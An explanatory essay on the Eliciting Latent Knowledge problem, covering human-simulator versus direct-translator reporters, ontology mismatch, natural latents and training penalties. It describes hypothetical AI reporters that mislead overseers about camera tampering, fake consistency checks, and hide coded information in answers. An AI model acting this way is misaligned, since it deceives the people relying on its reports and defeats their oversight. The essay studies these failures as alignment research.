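They concede that the physics example isn't very realistic and could not continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they claim more broadly that other differences between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. They also note that existing networks are so complicated inside that translating them may already take a lot of bits.

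### Objects made of cells

The Game of Life example, in which the predictor tracks single cells and people see only block counts, makes the comparison concrete. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. In Christiano and colleagues' detailed version, each block measures 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and people recognise five kinds of object:

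| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | How often an "active" region produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | 3% |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | 1% |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | 2% |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | 0.1% |

"Active" is a catch-all for regions whose count grows and shrinks unpredictably, which happens after two objects collide. People call a region "stable" if it has stopped changing but they can't say what it is.

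Each object is a pattern of cells that people have never seen. Four live cells in a square behave like object A. Each has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Three live cells in a horizontal row behave like B. The two end cells have only one live neighbour each and die, while the dead cells above and below the middle one have three and come to life. The row becomes vertical, and at the next step it turns back.

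To answer a question about a D, the translator needs the D's cell pattern, while the simulator needs the rules in the table. Christiano and colleagues assume that every other operation is simple, so the remaining comparison is between the length of the translator's list of patterns and the length of the rules people reason by.

Now suppose the familiar objects are much larger. People still see a spaceship made of a million cells as one thing, and the rule "size 1,000,000, moves diagonally" is only a few digits longer than "size 5, moves diagonally". The translator has to record whether each cell in the pattern is alive, so its list grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human rules lengthen more slowly.

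Some invented numbers show where the two lengths cross. Suppose each of the five patterns fits in a box of n cells, at one bit per cell, and the human rules take 2,000 bits, plus log₂ n bits for the size of each object.

| Cells per pattern (n) | Translator's patterns, in bits | Simulator's human rules, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 2,033 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,100 |

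The translator is shorter than the simulator until the patterns reach about 409 cells, after which it is longer. The predictor needs only the same few rules about neighbours however large the patterns are, so even a predictor with a very short description can require a long translation.

A training method that favoured fast models would not necessarily favour the translator either. The translator has to check every cell in an object to recognise it, but Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, so the time human inference takes grows more slowly than the object's size.

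These bit counts are for a translator that stores each pattern cell by cell. A regular pattern would take fewer bits. The translator might also store a few facts about an object and search the predictor's world for something that fits them. Christiano and colleagues mention this idea for diamonds, which people might identify as rare, hard, sparkly things found in the Earth's mantle. A few such facts could be enough to identify the right arrangement of particles. The translator would then be much shorter, but something would have to run the search.

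*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* (2021) shows what could go wrong in an earlier version of the example, where people tell apart still regions, churning "soup" and small moving gliders. They use a glider to take a measurement and surround its path with thick walls of still cells. An attacker turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so that it looks still in every observation. Other objects can then get in and deflect the glider. The human simulator reports an intact wall, although the predictor has been tracking the soup cell by cell.

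The earlier version also makes the simulator look shorter. It assumes that every reporter has to learn the human model, because people ask their questions in human terms, and that the simulator then needs only a few more bits. Christiano and colleagues use assumptions that favor the translator more: it can skip the human rules and store only the patterns, while the simulator must store all of the rules. The simulator is still shorter if the patterns are large enough.

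### Whether training finds the best-scoring model

So far, we have treated training as if it picked models by their loss and length. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* against inferring what a trained system will be like from the score used to train it. The essay is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but it need not make the robot care about the button.

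Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that heads for red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to training with a loss. However, a later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, a family of reinforcement-learning methods.

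Most of this argument does not count against the human simulator, because the simulator doesn't need a goal. Turner's example of the red object describes the same kind of tie when the labels have no errors, since giving the label and reporting what happened then always coincide.

The argument has more force when some labels are wrong. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to what the network already computes, so a reporter that began by translating might end up as a translator with a few exceptions, even though the simulator fits the labels better. The starting point could also favour the simulator. A language model learns to predict human writing before it is trained to answer questions about a vault, so it already has the machinery for predicting what people would say. Turner has since given up a comparable argument about reward, because language models already have a concept of reward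 when reinforcement learning starts.

### Counting and simplicity

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a different inference, which is that advanced AIs will be schemers because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Schemers behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers learned to add, even though about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit all 992 answers and nearly all of them do very badly on other problems.

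Bad solutions are not hard to reach. Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, deliberately trained image classifiers that were almost perfect on their training data but close to random guessing on new images. Ordinary training had instead found a network that got 98.5% of new images right, even though some of the bad classifiers lay near it.

The argument about reporters compares two particular rules, the translator and the simulator, and does not depend on counting. Both rules do well on new videos of the ordinary kind, and a bias against memorised answers would help them equally. According to the 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the more numerous outcome in a counting argument is the likelier one only if there is no strong reason to expect the other. The results on addition and image classification give a strong reason not to expect memorisation, but they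 do not compare a translator with a simulator.

Belrose and Pope's objection to simplicity arguments is more damaging. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. If the language is one in which whatever training is likely to find has a short description, "simpler" just means "likelier" and cannot explain why training finds it. If the language is chosen in some other way, somebody has to show that the things with short descriptions are also the things gradient descent learns easily. Christiano gives no such evidence for his figures of 1,000 and 10,000 bits. The bit count in the Game of Life comparison is well defined, but a pattern that takes a million bits to write down might be easy or hard for a network to learn.

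Belrose and Pope prefer to reason from the measured biases of neural networks. One is a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. This might count against the human simulator, whose answer flips from "missing" to "safe" when a thief's screen goes up slightly faster. But if the predictor's state represents the two attempts very differently, the flip would be consistent with this bias.

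In the discussion of their essay, one participant argued that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so someone who counts settings instead of functions should expect networks to generalise. Another added that the simplest way to generalise need not be the one the developers want. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in the same discussion, an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to go right, not to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this.

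That result is encouraging for developers who can arrange cases where two rules disagree, because a few such cases might be enough to produce the right rule. With the vault, however, the developers would need footage that fools even their best labellers, and the correct answer to go with it.

Christiano and colleagues want an argument that training reliably produces the translator, even when translation is long and simulation is short. They count a training strategy as a failure if a predictor could plausibly work in a way that leads to the wrong reporter, "regardless of how likely that is". Evidence that networks often generalise well therefore does not meet their standard.

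Nobody can derive a probability of failure from their argument either. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. If someone established an equally low figure for human simulators, a developer might reasonably accept the risk, but the training strategy would still fail ARC's test.

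## Why the failure was recast as ontology mismatch

In the Game of Life example, the translator becomes longer than the simulator because the predictor tracks cells while people see objects. If both described the world in the same terms, the translator would have almost nothing to specify. By December 2021, ARC had come to treat this difference in ontology as a crucial part of the problem. Christiano's earlier explanations had been about information that nobody can check, wrong labels, and predictors that model people. Other researchers had been writing about changes of ontology for ten years, but they worried about an AI's goals, not its answers.

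### Goals that lose their meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on the subject, describes an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, in which case the goal no longer determines which states the agent should prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

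One way to avoid the mismatch is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejected this because builders care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs may manipulate whatever produces them. The human simulator has the same weakness because it uses the footage to translate into human terms.

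De Blanc looked instead for a direct map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of the new state s. Strictly, φ returns probabilities over old states, and the value of s is the average of U over them. The function c does the same job when it translates the AI's histories into human ones. To find φ without labels, de Blanc searched for a pair of maps, φ and a rough inverse, that let each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into old terms, predicting an action's effect with the old model and translating back should give nearly the same forecast as the new model gives directly. After translation, the two models should also predict similar sensory data.

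The test case was a corridor. An agent believes that the corridor has four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. A simple search found this map:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
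| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore stand on the fifth square, as one would expect. The three middle squares look identical, but De Blanc's map distinguishes them by what the agent would see after moving. For example, a step left brings the left end into view from square 2 but not from square 4.

The corridor does not test the kind of failure that threatens the vault, because the agent can always see whether it has reached the right-hand end. De Blanc also described the method as ad hoc and said it required too much computation for large ontologies. In 2021 Christiano considered a similar condition, that making a change (such as rotating the camera a little) and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the change. He found this appealing but could not make it work, because he saw no good way to learn which change in the AI's model corresponds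 to "rotate the camera" without going through the observations again.

De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and there the problem got its present name and a standard example. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. The Arbital page *Ontology identification problem* explains that diamond was chosen because it has a crisp definition, carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, which avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values. But if the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic and the AI later discovers nuclear physics, the AI still has to find the carbon atoms in its new model.

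Nobody labels anything in this example, so neither labelling errors nor a model of the labeller can explain the difficulty. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that the name "ontology identification" covers many problems that need different methods, and that one large group of them comes from changes in how finely a model divides up the world.

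### Information that nobody can check

Christiano took a different approach to the problem in 2020, using the idea of inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check also reports it correctly. For example, what Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and listen. Her thoughts may be inaccessible even if a model that predicts her words represents them in detail, because somebody still has to specify how to turn that representation into a report people can understand.

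In the discussion, a reader objected that a model might give false answers when nobody can check them. Christiano replied that false answers would not make the information accessible. A model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made Neptune's weight accessible.

Christiano's "instrumental policy" is a more general form of the human simulator. Suppose developers write a loss that rewards correct answers where people can check them, and plausible, consistent answers elsewhere. People can compute this loss, so it is accessible, and a model can learn the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer minimizes it. Alex Flint quotes Christiano's definition in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* and warns that a description can seem plausible to people while having little to do with the truth.

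Christiano worried about competition between AI systems. He compared the danger to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would neglect its code and use up its customers' goodwill, because it measures neither. Similarly, an AI with an easily measured goal can use everything it knows to pursue that goal, but developers can direct an AI towards human flourishing only if they can find out which plans lead to it.

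This diagnosis was correct but so broad that it was little help in deciding what to repair. A loss can depend only on what people can check, whether the failure comes from a careless labeller or from a predictor with alien concepts.

### Three diagnoses compared

Christiano's 2021 posts were more specific. The first gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model: labels contain predictable errors, and an AI that already models people can reuse that model. A later post added world-model mismatch, which he described as a similar problem that might need new ideas. This problem can arise even if the AI has no other reason to model people. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* resulted from a week's work with him on this problem, and now has a note that ARC's report has made it obsolete.

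| Diagnosis | What it assumes | What would fix it | Can the simulator still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad labels | People make mistakes that the model can predict | Removing every wrong label | Yes. The reporters tie, and inductive bias may favour the simulator |
| Reuse | The predictor models people, and the reporter can read that model | Keeping the reporter from using that model | Yes. The reporter can contain its own model of human reasoning |
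| Mismatch | The predictor's ontology is so different that translation is long | A short translation between the ontologies | Less easily. A preference for simplicity could select the translator, if the first two problems are also fixed |

The formulas for the two reporters show why the third fix would matter. HumanAnswer requires the human model's probabilities P and its account O of how events produce observations, while IntendedAnswer requires the translation c. If the AI's histories S′ were the same as the human histories S and described in the same way, c would leave each history unchanged and take almost no bits to specify, but P and O would be as long as before. With error-free labels, a training method that favors short descriptions would then tend to select IntendedAnswer.

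Even if the ontologies matched, a reporter that could reuse the predictor's model of people might still learn to simulate a human, because that might take even fewer bits than translating directly. The three diagnoses therefore describe obstacles that can occur together. Mismatch is the obstacle that remains after developers clean the labels and prevent reuse.

Christiano was not very confident that the translation, c, would be longer than the human model. Together, c and the AI's model largely determine the human model, so specifying c might be an efficient way to specify the human model too. He thought somebody should work through detailed examples before relying on the abstract argument.

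### Why two heads do not help with mismatch

Christiano's method with two output heads saved bits by requiring the predicted people to agree with the honest head. The original simulator only looked up what a person would say, so it had no separate account of language that would let it save bits in the same way.

Under ontology mismatch, the simulator contains an explicit human model W and a function that turns beliefs in W into answers, so it can impose the condition that the predicted people agree with those answers. On a correctly labelled dataset, its answers match the translator's, so the condition is equally hard to satisfy and both reporters receive the saving.

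The simulator may also receive a second one. W and the AI's model W′ describe the same world, so they should give similar forecasts in ordinary cases. Requiring this rules out most candidates for W and makes the right one cheaper to specify. Some invented numbers illustrate the result:

| Bits beyond the parts they share | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Translation c | 10,000 | 0 |
| Human model W | 0 | 14,000 |
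| Saving because W and W′ must forecast alike | 0 | −8,000 |
| Saving because predicted people must agree with the answers | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Total | 0 | −4,000 |

The human model takes more bits than the translation here, but the simulator still comes out 4,000 bits ahead. Different numbers could reverse the order. Christiano expects W to take few bits because people may have acquired their picture of the world by something like a search for simple models that predict everyday experience. If so, a preference for simplicity is almost ideally suited to finding W. There is no comparable reason to expect a randomly chosen translation to lead to the picture people actually have.

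### What ontology identification means

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, in which the predictor forecasts by inference in a probabilistic model. In this case, the model corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. MIRI's problem was to keep an agent's goal fixed while its ontology changed, whereas ARC's is to train a reporter that answers questions in human terms. A correct translation would help with both, but only in ARC's problem does a human simulator fit the same training labels.

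ARC's standard picture of an ontology mismatch comes from physics. People might think in terms of solid objects, simple fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while an AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void. Or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI describes everything as vibrating strings. ARC uses such cases mainly as simple examples.

An AI could also reason at a higher level than people do. Suppose it forecasts social change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. If someone asks whether a particular official has lost faith in a policy, the AI's forecasts don't cover that. It should in theory be possible to derive an answer from the AI's principles. But the AI should also be good at predicting what individuals say, so a reporter could instead learn to predict what people would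 conclude about the official.

The cases that worry ARC most have no such tidy relation between levels. Christiano and colleagues call these mismatches "messy" and give the example of large language models, where people can recognise some internal structures but not many others. The models' computation may rely mostly on human concepts that researchers have not yet found. Or some of it may be alien and have no short explanation, and the models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. It would then become less clear whether a model's words reflect what it has computed or only predict what a person would say.

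We may be able to understand even an alien model. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the beings who simulate our universe give us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way to turn its state into video. Discovering the program ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we could run it and watch ourselves walking around, we might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious when we found it. ARC was not satisfied with this hope and wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, because simply training a reporter on examples labelled by people may produce a human simulator again.

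Translation into human terms also loses whatever people have no concept for. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the human model does not, the translation omits them, and Alice's cough looks like bad luck. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He later came to think it was probably manageable, because events that people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences that people do understand. That left the narrower problem of misleading observations. Solving it requires an AI to report that the camera is showing a false picture, but does not require it to explain concepts its users lack.

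### How much of the problem is mismatch

Yudkowsky focuses more on the data and on the labeller as part of the AI's model. In *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, he considers telling a learning algorithm to find a direct relation between strawberries and labels, one that does not pass through its model of User2, who presses the labelling button. He warns that the AI might reintroduce the forbidden relation by learning extremely complicated properties of the object on the pedestal that amount to a description of how User2 reacts to it. He suggests capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough, or collecting everything the AI infers about User2 in one part of its model.

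These remedies assume that strawberries and User2 are each recognisable in the AI's model. If the mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones is messy, a developer might be unable to find them. But even an AI with perfectly human concepts could learn to predict User2's mistakes, so ontology identification would not resolve Yudkowsky's concern either.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge was ontology identification. They wrote that it might be 50% or 5%, and tentatively named learned optimisation as the other main part. A predictor might learn to build new models of parts of the world as it runs, or to reason towards goals, and a translator would then have to handle knowledge that the predictor did not have when training ended. Their rough hope was to apply the same methods again to learn what such an internal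 process knows. But they did not think anyone could separate the two difficulties precisely, and they distrusted research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other.

Christiano reached ontology identification by thinking about learned optimisation. He started from the case where training produces a capable agent with its own goals, and considered extracting the agent's knowledge instead of using the agent, so that people could act on that knowledge themselves. But if the knowledge is in an ontology they cannot interpret, they still cannot tell which of the agent's plans are dangerous.

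### Would a general solution prove too much?

Alex Flint and co-authors, in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, ask what would follow if somebody had an algorithm that solved the problem automatically. One of their examples is a predictor that translates Hungarian essays into English. The question is whether an essay is about astrology, and people label only essays written with a child's vocabulary. Flint and co-authors require two guarantees from the algorithm:

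- *Safety.* The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- *Generalisation.* It answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set that people labelled.

Every such "yes" is correct, so developers can add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor, perhaps on different data, and run the algorithm again. Combining the two reporters is safe because neither gives a false "yes". If a suitable predictor always exists while any cases remain, the process can continue until every case is answered correctly. Flint and co-authors did not show that it would reach that point, and they found no formal contradiction. But they find it suspicious that a small set of easy, factual examples could lead to an oracle that handles situations nobody has understood.

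They suspect it because extending a concept to a new situation often depends on what people want from it. They give the example of surgery that turns a dog's body into its mirror image, atom by atom. All its organs look healthy, but the dog starves because its reversed chemistry cannot use any food on Earth. Nobody would object to reversing a diamond in the same way. A reporter would seem to need information about people's values to stop applying "healthy" at the right point, and the labels did not contain that information.

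Readers raised several objections. In one, an algorithm meets the generalisation guarantee by ignoring a single space at the end of an essay. Each round adds essays with one more space, and the process continues forever without the algorithm learning anything about difficult Hungarian. Flint and co-authors agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as one that each round solves a certain share of the remaining cases.

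Another objection was that repeated training cannot create information that the original labels lack. Flint and co-authors replied that the rounds might be steps in working out what those labels already imply, and that nobody knows how much they imply. Another problem was that real reporters make mistakes. If each round had an independent 1% chance of admitting a false "yes", the chance of 100 rounds without one would be only 37%. Flint and co-authors suggested accepting a case only when several reporters agree, but a reader pointed out that those reporters could share the same errors.

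The argument is weaker against ARC's version of the problem, because ARC asks only for a reporter that does not give an answer the model clearly knows to be worse than another. A direct translator is still wrong whenever the predictor is wrong, so its answers would not be safe enough to use as new labels round after round. ARC also leaves aside cases where the meaning of the question is unclear. A reader of Flint and co-authors similarly suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" and choosing plans whose outcomes are clear. This would help with a diamond that someone takes apart and reassembles, but not with the dog if the reporter failed to detect that "healthy" had become ambiguous, though asking whether the dog would be able to eat should reveal the problem.

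ARC uses a man called Bob to illustrate how much it does expect. When asked for a random number, Bob says "7" because tiny machines have influenced his brain. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people expect no better one. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and it makes him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, reporting that he learned the answer at school would be plainly wrong.

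### When concepts are sure to translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes the opposite approach and proves conditions under which a translation must exist. It is part of the research on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin.

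Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model has a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's has Λᴮ. The theorem assumes that

- the two models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint probabilities;
- in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known, so that the latent variable explains everything they have in common.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine Λᴬ. A latent variable that satisfies both redundancy and the earlier condition is a natural latent.

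The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Λᴬ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these values are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Λᴬ is fixed once Λᴮ is known. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. Λᴬ must be a function of his latent variable in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

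Temperature is a standard example. You can measure the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either of two separate portions, whose molecular details are otherwise roughly independent. De Blanc's agent might therefore be able to keep its goal after learning quantum physics. If its old and new models agree about the two portions, and the new model fully explains what the portions have in common, then the new model determines the temperature even if it contains no atoms.

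The theorem also holds approximately. If the independence condition fails by at most ε₁ bits and the redundancy condition by at most ε₂ bits, then Λᴮ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

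Such an error can include rare deception. Suppose that two stretches of footage show the diamond every night, but on one night in a thousand both are fake and the diamond is gone. Each stretch then leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the theorem allows an error of 0.023 bits even if independence holds exactly. Someone who knows only the one-in-a-thousand rate also has just 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is compatible with a translation that is wrong every night the footage is fake.

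Better observations could make the bound useful. If X₂ were a reliable inspection of the vault, it would determine whether the diamond was there, but redundancy requires the footage to determine this too, and it still would not. The first assumption is also demanding. The theorem applies only to observations about which the predictor and people agree, but the predictor is valuable because it forecasts some things better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

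Where the theorem applies, it guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short. Bob's latent variable may be the raw footage X₁, in which case the translation itself must recognise a diamond in the pixels. But Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that a system that can pass only limited information between X₁ and X₂ will often represent a natural latent directly, because a natural latent contains no more information than is needed to link them. The translator might need only a few bits to find concepts that a predictor represents this way.

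## Penalties meant to favour the honest reporter

Developers cannot count on a predictor whose concepts are easy to translate. If the human simulator is shorter than the direct translator and fits the labels equally well, they need another way to steer training towards honesty. They could score a reporter partly on how it arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

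total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty.

λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the sample code uses 0.1. When the labels have no errors, both reporters have the same answer loss, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss.

A penalty can also offset some labelling errors. In the example with the fake displays, the translator's answer loss is 0.046 nats per video higher than the simulator's. With λ at 0.1, the translator has the lower total loss if its penalty is more than 0.46 per video below the simulator's. If λ stays fixed, this advantage does not shrink as the dataset grows, because the loss includes the penalty for every video.

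It is hard to find a penalty that is reliably smaller for the translator than for the simulator. A penalty on the reporter's length favours the simulator whenever the translator is longer, so Christiano and colleagues looked at other differences between the two.

### Time spent answering

A penalty on computing time seems to favour the translator. To say whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the translator may only have to look up a few of the predictor's conclusions, whereas the simulator has to work out what a person would believe about the whole scene.

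But translation can also slow down as predictors grow, as it would with large objects in the Game of Life. A simulator that took the same time for a predictor of any size would eventually be faster than translation.

The simulator's time may not be constant, however. To match the labels of well-informed people, it has to reason as well as it can with human concepts, and some of that reasoning may be very slow. The translator can reuse the results of the hard inference the predictor has already done in its own terms. The time this saves could grow as predictors become more capable.

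Christiano and colleagues answer that the training cases may not need any slow reasoning. If it is easy to infer what happened in each video using human concepts, the simulator stays fast. Adding very hard puzzles, such as encrypted messages, does not help if the predictor cannot solve them either, because the translator then has nothing to look up. The developers need a dataset of questions that the labellers can answer, that the predictor has already solved, and that are slow to solve with human concepts. The dataset must also offer no other shortcut that saves the simulator more time than translating would. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones.

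Christiano and colleagues would also settle for the fastest reporter using direct translation as one of several shortcuts. Training would at least have produced the translation, and developers might be able to separate it from the rest. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter to contain a translation.

### Answering before the video is ready

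The predictor produces its forecast video at the end of its calculations. The simulator needs that video, while the translator can use earlier results. A penalty can therefore favour the translator by counting all the computation used to produce the values the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work itself.

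Suppose a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips in full view. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft takes place. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe.

In the counterexample, a more careful thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is compromised, it is certain that viewers will think the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the thief will take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor works out the tampering after 20 units of computing, the theft after 60 and the video after 100. The translator needs 60 units and the plain simulator needs 100. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can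 show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so gives the wrong answer, but it needs only 20 units plus whatever it uses to look for such arguments.

Error-free training would not expose this reporter, because people are right about every training video. The shortcut only has to save time on some of them. It could then do a lot of harm in use, because the system searches for plans that people will approve and may find this kind of tampering, which still gets the answer "safe".

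### Comparing answers across situations

A human simulator treats each video separately, so its answers about different videos may not fit together. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising such inconsistencies. For example, the developers have reason to be suspicious if two plans and their footage are almost the same, but the reporter mentions tampering only in the case where people could see it.

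In their worked example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over a large set of plans, the vault stops him 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so the diamond appears safe in about 2% of cases. Some plans have a feature X, which means they access the same location in memory repeatedly. This can corrupt the camera's memory, and the predictor accounts for that by putting the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. People can notice X but do not know what it does, so their estimate stays at 1%. Both the predictor and the people put the chance that the vault stops the thief at 1%.

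Given X, the predictor puts the chance that the diamond appears safe at about 50%, while people would put it at 2%. The simulator takes the predictor's 50% and explains it in human terms. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for a visible diamond, so the simulator gives each about 25%. It rarely reports both, because either one alone explains the picture.

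| Probability given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

(Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for the simulator's "both", but the method behind their other figures gives about 0.25%.)

In the translator's answers, the two events are independent. The simulator's answers make them strongly anticorrelated, because it combines one model's forecast with another model's explanation. If the predictor also assigned a visible diamond only a 2% probability, the simulator would report 1% for each event and 0.01% for both, and the correlation would vanish. A real vault might have the resources for only one of the two, which would make them anticorrelated anyway, but the simulator would still exaggerate the effect. Developers can predict the direction of the simulator's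 error by checking whether people assign a visible diamond a higher or lower probability than the predictor does.

A reporter could fake consistency by starting with the simulator's answers and adjusting any that the check would flag. In this example, it could report 29.3% for tampering, 29.3% for a safe diamond and 8.6% for both. These answers make tampering and a safe diamond independent, since 0.293² is 0.086, and they still imply a 50% chance that the diamond appears safe (29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6). They pass the check but put the chance that the diamond is safe 29 times too high. With a slightly larger adjustment, the reporter could seem more consistent than the translator.

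To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter needs information about how people's expectations differ from the predictor's forecasts. Running the predictor on many plans would provide this but take too long. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model of intermediate size could be enough. Suppose the human model has size N, the predictor a trillion times N, and the intermediate model 2N. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, running the intermediate model a thousand times takes about 2,000N, which is negligible next to running the predictor.

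"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that some way of faking consistency probably always exists, because people don't establish the truth by consistency alone. They also rely on simplicity to choose between consistent stories. The report treats it as much less certain that faking always takes little computation. If developers pick the situations to compare at random, a reporter cannot know which of its other answers it has to match. A result in complexity theory gives some support to the hope that faking is hard. A verifier with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because separated liars find it hard to keep their stories consistent.

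### Proposals from the 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals in January and February 2022. It received 197, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Each prize-winning proposal withstood every counterexample ARC had listed up to then, but ARC then described new counterexamples to each family of winning proposals.

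Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the situation changes a little, as the human simulator's can when a thief's screen goes up slightly faster. The penalty requires a measure of how much the situation has changed, and the natural choice is the change in the predictor's internal state. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change the state only slightly but greatly change the world it describes, so an honest translator's answers would also change a lot. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world itself can change abruptly. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

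Other entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. Rewarding varied answers fails, because a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Sixteen entries on ARC's list, from entrants including Carl Shulman and Mary Phuong, instead rewarded answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random stories would be hard for the second AI to use.

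A reporter could still pass information in code. If "yes" and "yes, it is" mean the same to people, the choice between them can carry one bit to the second AI. Restricting answers to a fixed form removes that channel, and consistency checks make it harder to invent answers to questions that people cannot settle. But the reporter can still choose some details freely, so it could encode information in a made-up account of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can avoid asking such remote questions, but when tampering is plausible, the footage leaves many relevant details unsettled, including whether any tampering took place.

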